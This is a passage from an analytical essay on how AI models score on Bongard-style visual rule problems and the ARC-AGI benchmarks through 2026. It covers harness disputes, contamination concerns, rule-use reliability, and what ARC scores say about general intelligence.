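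The headline comparison does not establish this, because it sets one model's score on images against the average of twelve models on text. The paper also reports results for four models that accept both images and text. On free-form problems, these four averaged 62.6 per cent in the visual condition and 62.4 per cent with drawing programs plus an image of the thirteenth drawing. On basic shapes they did slightly worse with the programs. Exact descriptions therefore brought these four models no clear gain.

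Drawing programs also change the task. In a free-form problem the rule is a sequence of strokes, so a model may only need to find the same sequence in several texts. Shuffling the strokes of the thirteenth drawing cut accuracy from 78 to 58 per cent, which shows how much the models relied on the order. With basic shapes, a model has to work out from the instructions what the figure looks like. This seems to be hard, and a person might also struggle to recognize a trapezoid from a list of lengths and angles. When Vaishnav and Tammet told the models the rule, average accuracy on basic shapes rose only from 69 to 70 per cent, so finding the rule was not the main obstacle there.

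Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025) built Bongard-RWR, a set of 60 problems that express Bongard's abstract rules in photographs instead of line drawings. Their problem about arrows, for instance, shows real things that point in the same or different directions. If models failed on Bongard's problems only because line drawings are unfamiliar, they should do better on the photographs.

Replacing the original pictures with photographs did not help the small open model LLaVA-1.6 7B, according to a summary of the results in *BMRS* (2026). The model solved none of the problems in either form, but it solved 5 per cent of problems about people handling objects and 12 per cent of problems about everyday scenes. This suggests that the kind of rule matters more than the kind of picture. However, scores of zero on both sets cannot show whether one is harder, and the colours and backgrounds in photographs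 may hide an abstract rule.

Sixty problems are also too few for firm conclusions about particular kinds of rule. In *Bongard-RWR+*, Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) used an image generator to expand the set to 5,400 problems, and discarded the 30 per cent of images that did not clearly show the intended rule. They tested four open models. The best, InternVL 2.5 78B, chose the right rule 91 per cent of the time when given two options and 57 per cent of the time when given sixteen. With sixteen options, it scored close to 75 per cent on coarse concepts such as shape and size, but below 50 per cent on contour, rotation and angle, which depend on finer detail.

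When the models had to put a new picture on the correct side without a list of rules, all four scored between 48 and 50 per cent, which is chance. Their scores rose slightly, to between 51 and 58 per cent, when they worked from InternVL's written descriptions of the pictures. On an easier version with more varied pictures, using descriptions raised InternVL's own score from 55 to 67 per cent. A description cannot contain more than the model saw, so the models must have seen useful details that they failed to use when comparing the images directly. They still made many mistakes with descriptions, and the experiment cannot show whether the descriptions left out the important detail or the models overlooked it.

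Neither explanation covers all the failures of these older models. GPT-4o could not identify which way a spiral turned, and better reasoning would not have fixed that. On no. 8, the models identified the position of each figure correctly but never used it. Linhares's point is that the right description of one picture depends on the others. This suggests why the two explanations are hard to separate in general, since a model that looks for the wrong thing will also describe the pictures badly.

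### Models released in 2026

A search in late 2026 found no scores for 2026 models on Bongard's original 100 problems. The published failures on those problems come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how current models perform. Results on two new sets of problems give some idea of what has changed.

*BMRS*, from June 2026, consists of 122 problems made from satellite and aerial photographs. It is named after Bongard and Maksimov. The solver has to state the rule in words, as in the original format. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved 89.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.9 per cent, while 113 people, who each saw up to 20 problems, averaged 74.5 per cent. Both models beat the human average on every type of rule, including spatial ones, where people scored 53 per cent. The best open model, Qwen-3-VL, solved 42.6 per cent.

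Since the problems were new, the models could not have memorized the solutions, although one of ChatGPT's responses mentioned an earlier Bongard-style test by name. Many of the rules concern familiar things, such as boats versus aircraft, and Bongard's set has no rules of this kind. The scores therefore show that leading models can find and state a rule from twelve pictures at least as well as people, but not how well they would do on Bongard's own problems, such as those about necks and spirals.

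*RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, October 2026) reported less favourable results on computer-generated arrangements of simple shapes. In the main test set, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol chose the right rule from a list in 69 per cent of problems but stated it correctly in only 21 per cent. In a second set, every rule combined two conditions, such as "more outlined than filled objects" and "filled objects above outlined ones". The model chose the right rule in 84 per cent of these problems and stated it correctly in 5 per cent.

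This resembles the difference between o1's scores of 91 with ten options and 43 without, but the size of the gap is uncertain because a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, graded the stated rules. It agreed with human graders on 94 per cent of a sample of 400, but since most answers in the study were wrong, a grader could agree that often and still often miss correct ones. The combined rules are also demanding, because an answer that gives only one of the two conditions fails. GPT-6-Sol did understand the rules when it was given them. When Xu and colleagues asked it to turn a rule into a program that draws examples, more than 80 per cent of the resulting scenes were correct.

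## What ARC scores show about general intelligence

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, tests major new models as they appear, so ARC has a fuller record of results than Bongard's problems. The organization aims to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

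In June 2024 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether the biggest language model might reach 80 per cent on ARC within a year (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). Chollet doubted it, and said he would want to know how a model had got such a score, since developers could train it on millions of similar puzzles. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of one adapting on the fly to tasks new relative to its training data.

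OpenAI's o3 passed 80 per cent six months later. According to Chollet's announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, o3 scored 75.7 per cent on unpublished puzzles within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent earlier that year. OpenAI gave no price for the larger configuration, but Willison estimated that running it on the 400 public puzzles cost about $1.15 million.

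Chollet's forecast was therefore wrong, unless o3 doesn't count as a language model, which Willison thought possible. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, but there are only 400. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not, but he did not consider it AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In January 2025 he wrote that passing ARC shows a system has "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how much.

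ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the original set became known as ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of the original puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, so a program with enough computing power can solve many of them by brute-force search. ARC-AGI-2 has rules with several steps that depend on one another and rules that change with context.

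ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs as well as on whether it completes the levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, two leading models of spring 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores that followed:

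| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
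| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Systems with much smaller budgets now also score highly. ARC Prize runs a yearly contest for open-source systems that work offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, and that the best offline system on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 per cent.

### The harness dispute

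The last column of the table mixes results from two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its input, memory and tools. A game may take hundreds of moves, and the harness sends the model a series of requests during play. In ARC Prize's standard harness, only the model's own notes carry over from one request to the next. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

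ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both. Astra is the strongest GPT-6 model. Its reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, own notes only | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, own notes only (nearest $1,000) | Cost, reasoning preserved (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
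| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The dispute had begun with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 38.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, compared with 7.8 per cent in the standard harness (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize replied that comparisons between companies are fair only if every model gets the same setup. Chollet then ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, if testers report them along with the cost.

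ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which supplies all the information a player needs. That harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Preserved reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people can remember what they were thinking a move ago and would probably play worse if they forgot everything except a few notes.

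Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores come from different harnesses. That criticism is right, but the article's title goes too far, because Astra, the newer model, did far better than Sol with either kind of harness. With only their own notes, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent. With preserved reasoning, Sol scored 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test and Astra 99.9 per cent in ARC Prize's.

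Astra also needed few actions. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the run that scored 98.6 per cent, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

Chollet's definition of intelligence measures skill acquisition relative to both prior knowledge and experience. The number of actions measures only how much experience Astra needed within a game. It excludes what Astra learned in training, so it does not show that Astra acquires skills more efficiently than a person in Chollet's sense.

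### Were the puzzles new?

Chollet meant ARC's test puzzles to be new to developers as well as to models. ARC Prize keeps them unpublished, but developers know what kind of puzzle to expect and can prepare for it. Vahdati and colleagues describe a specialized system with 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and another with 76,000 that scored at least 20 per cent. Both are far smaller than a commercial language model. Their scores are not evidence of ability at anything else, just as Deep Blue's skill at chess was not.

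A general-purpose model may also have had special preparation for a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests this as one explanation for Claude Opus 5's jump to 30.2 per cent, since Anthropic developed the model after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Anthropic had not explained the gain. The article notes that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with two other models and improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

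In one of Ning's games, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, probably because it recognized them from something similar. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one unusual game could be an exception and that a broader gain was still possible. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3.

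The same question arises for Astra, which OpenAI released more than five months after ARC-AGI-3. Its low action counts don't settle the question, because anyone who has practised on many similar games will pick up the next one quickly. Astra's score is good evidence that it can work out new games of this type, but weaker evidence about how it would do on types of task that nobody at OpenAI had thought of.

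### Did the models find the intended rule?

A solver can produce a correct grid by following the wrong rule, so Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) tested each concept many times in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. They wrote ten ARC-style tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with three test grids per task. A solver that has grasped a concept should get most of that concept's 30 grids right.

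People scored between 83 and 97 per cent on every concept. The scores of the winning program from a 2020 ARC contest varied much more, from 77 per cent on grids about extending something to a boundary to 37 per cent on those about moving something to a boundary. GPT-4 scored between 3 and 33 per cent. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method of scoring each concept separately still applies.

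In September 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked whether newer models could use a rule in several ways. Besides the usual test, they set five others for each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. The model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair that does;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
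- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

The five models dated from mid-2026 or earlier and included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These three produced the correct output grid for 84 to 89 per cent of tasks, and the other two for 63 and 73 per cent. But the models passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of tasks, which was 25 to 52 percentage points below their usual scores. On one task, GPT-5.4 produced the correct grid but failed all five extra tests.

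Some of this drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passes each test 85 per cent of the time will pass all five only 44 per cent of the time if its errors are independent. The models did better than this kind of calculation predicts from their separate test scores.

Much of the rest looks like unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 tasks were in both sets. Beger and colleagues then retested it on 20 tasks where it had passed all five. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when given each of the five tests once, and in 20.2 per cent when given a single test five times. Without the test of inventing a new pair, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent, so using different tests exposed failures only slightly more often than repeating one.

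Beger and colleagues also found that models often contradict a rule they have correctly written as a program. When the program was right and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21 per cent of the time. This result is less informative than it seems, because a wrong answer will normally disagree with a correct program. Each test also began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to find the rule again without seeing its own program.

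On 50 new tasks that Beger and colleagues made by hand, the models passed all five tests only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured how people do on these five tests. The team checked only that at least one colleague could produce the correct output grid. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. The results show that a correct grid from these models was weak evidence that they could use the rule reliably, but not whether the same is true of Astra.

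ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder for a model to succeed with wrong rules, because later levels of a game build on earlier ones. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects into matching shapes, and it never recovered. A model that completes nearly every level in fewer actions than most people is unlikely to have misunderstood many of the games. Astra's notes support this, since it tracked objects, positions and planned moves in a compact notation it had devised.

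### Do ARC scores predict other abilities?

In his 2019 paper, Chollet listed several weaknesses of ARC. He had no measure of how far the test puzzles went beyond the training puzzles, and he thought a thousand puzzles might overlap enough to permit shortcuts. He also had not established ARC's validity, by which he meant how well scores predict performance outside the test. He proposed large studies of human test-takers and, once machines could solve ARC, studies of how useful those machines were at other tasks.

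Even a model's score on one version of ARC can be a poor guide to its score on the next. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 was two points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 but 22 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness accounts for much of that deficit. Still, both models scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 30 per cent or less on ARC-AGI-3, a drop that no one would have expected from the ARC-AGI-2 scores alone.

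The models that do well on ARC are also strong in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the research group Epoch AI's mathematics index. On Epoch's software engineering index, Astra scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167.

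In October 2026, Epoch also graded the models on its own work, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 per cent. The round had 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

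*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two tied on ARC-AGI-1 that month and GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly ahead on the two later versions. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

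The test shows that a system can get a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score and still do mediocre research work. One likely reason is that ARC's games have fixed rules and a definite end, as ARC Prize acknowledges, while a researcher has to decide what is worth finding out and when the work is good enough. But a few tasks from one organization cannot settle whether ARC is valid in general. Failing them also does not show a lack of general intelligence, since most people would fail to meet the standards of a specialist research group.

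ARC may also miss the ability to learn over a longer period. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described an experiment in July in which models played the same complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. Epoch ran this test before Astra's release, so newer models may do better.

### What a low score shows

In early 2026 Vahdati and colleagues noted that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whatever method a system used. They concluded that AI had "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", the ability to combine known steps in new ways. By November, GPT-6.2's scores on the two versions were less than three points apart. The limitations were real for the systems of the time, but developers overcame them within a year, so "fundamental" was too strong.

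The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still, from under 1 per cent in spring to almost 100 per cent in September. The low scores probably had narrower causes than a lack of general intelligence. If they had shown such a lack, general intelligence would have had to appear within about half a year. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with its own notes and 98 per cent with preserved reasoning, so the lower score did not mean it was unable to learn the games.

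The scoring also makes failures look more complete than they are. Opus 4.7 received only 2.04 per cent for the game in which it finished the first level. Replays of the games reveal particular weaknesses that a score close to zero does not. In another game, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth action that it could rotate a container and by its sixth that it could dip the container in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 kept mistaking unfamiliar games for known ones such as Breakout.

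Human scores give another reason for caution. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the average person who took ARC-AGI-2 solved 60 per cent of it, and nobody concludes that people who scored below average lack general intelligence. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two people have solved each game, but a single person might not solve them all.

### Does the standard keep moving?

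ARC Prize has released a harder test each time models improved, so it could be accused of moving the standard to avoid admitting that AI has become general. When Astra came out, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space, while ARC Prize said it was not making that claim.

ARC Prize replies that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and AGI, so the tests have to change as the gap narrows. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The dates support this defence, since Chollet announced ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, two years before o3's success, and said in 2024 that passing the original test did not amount to AGI.

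The criticism is still partly right, because designers who look for tasks that people can do and models cannot may keep finding some even after models have overtaken people at most other things. A low score on a new version would then show that a gap exists, but not how large it is overall. And if no score on any version can count as proof of AGI, the series can only support the conclusion that AI has not reached it, until the designers run out of such tasks.

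Part of the dispute is also about how to define AGI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. That definition does not include speed of learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that more evidence about AI's abilities will not settle such differences, and that people should also ask who has the authority to set and revise a threshold. One organization designs ARC, certifies the scores and decides when to replace the test.

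ARC Prize calibrated ARC-AGI-3 on members of the public. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. If ordinary people can't do well on these new tests, a model's failure on them would not show that it falls short of general human intelligence.
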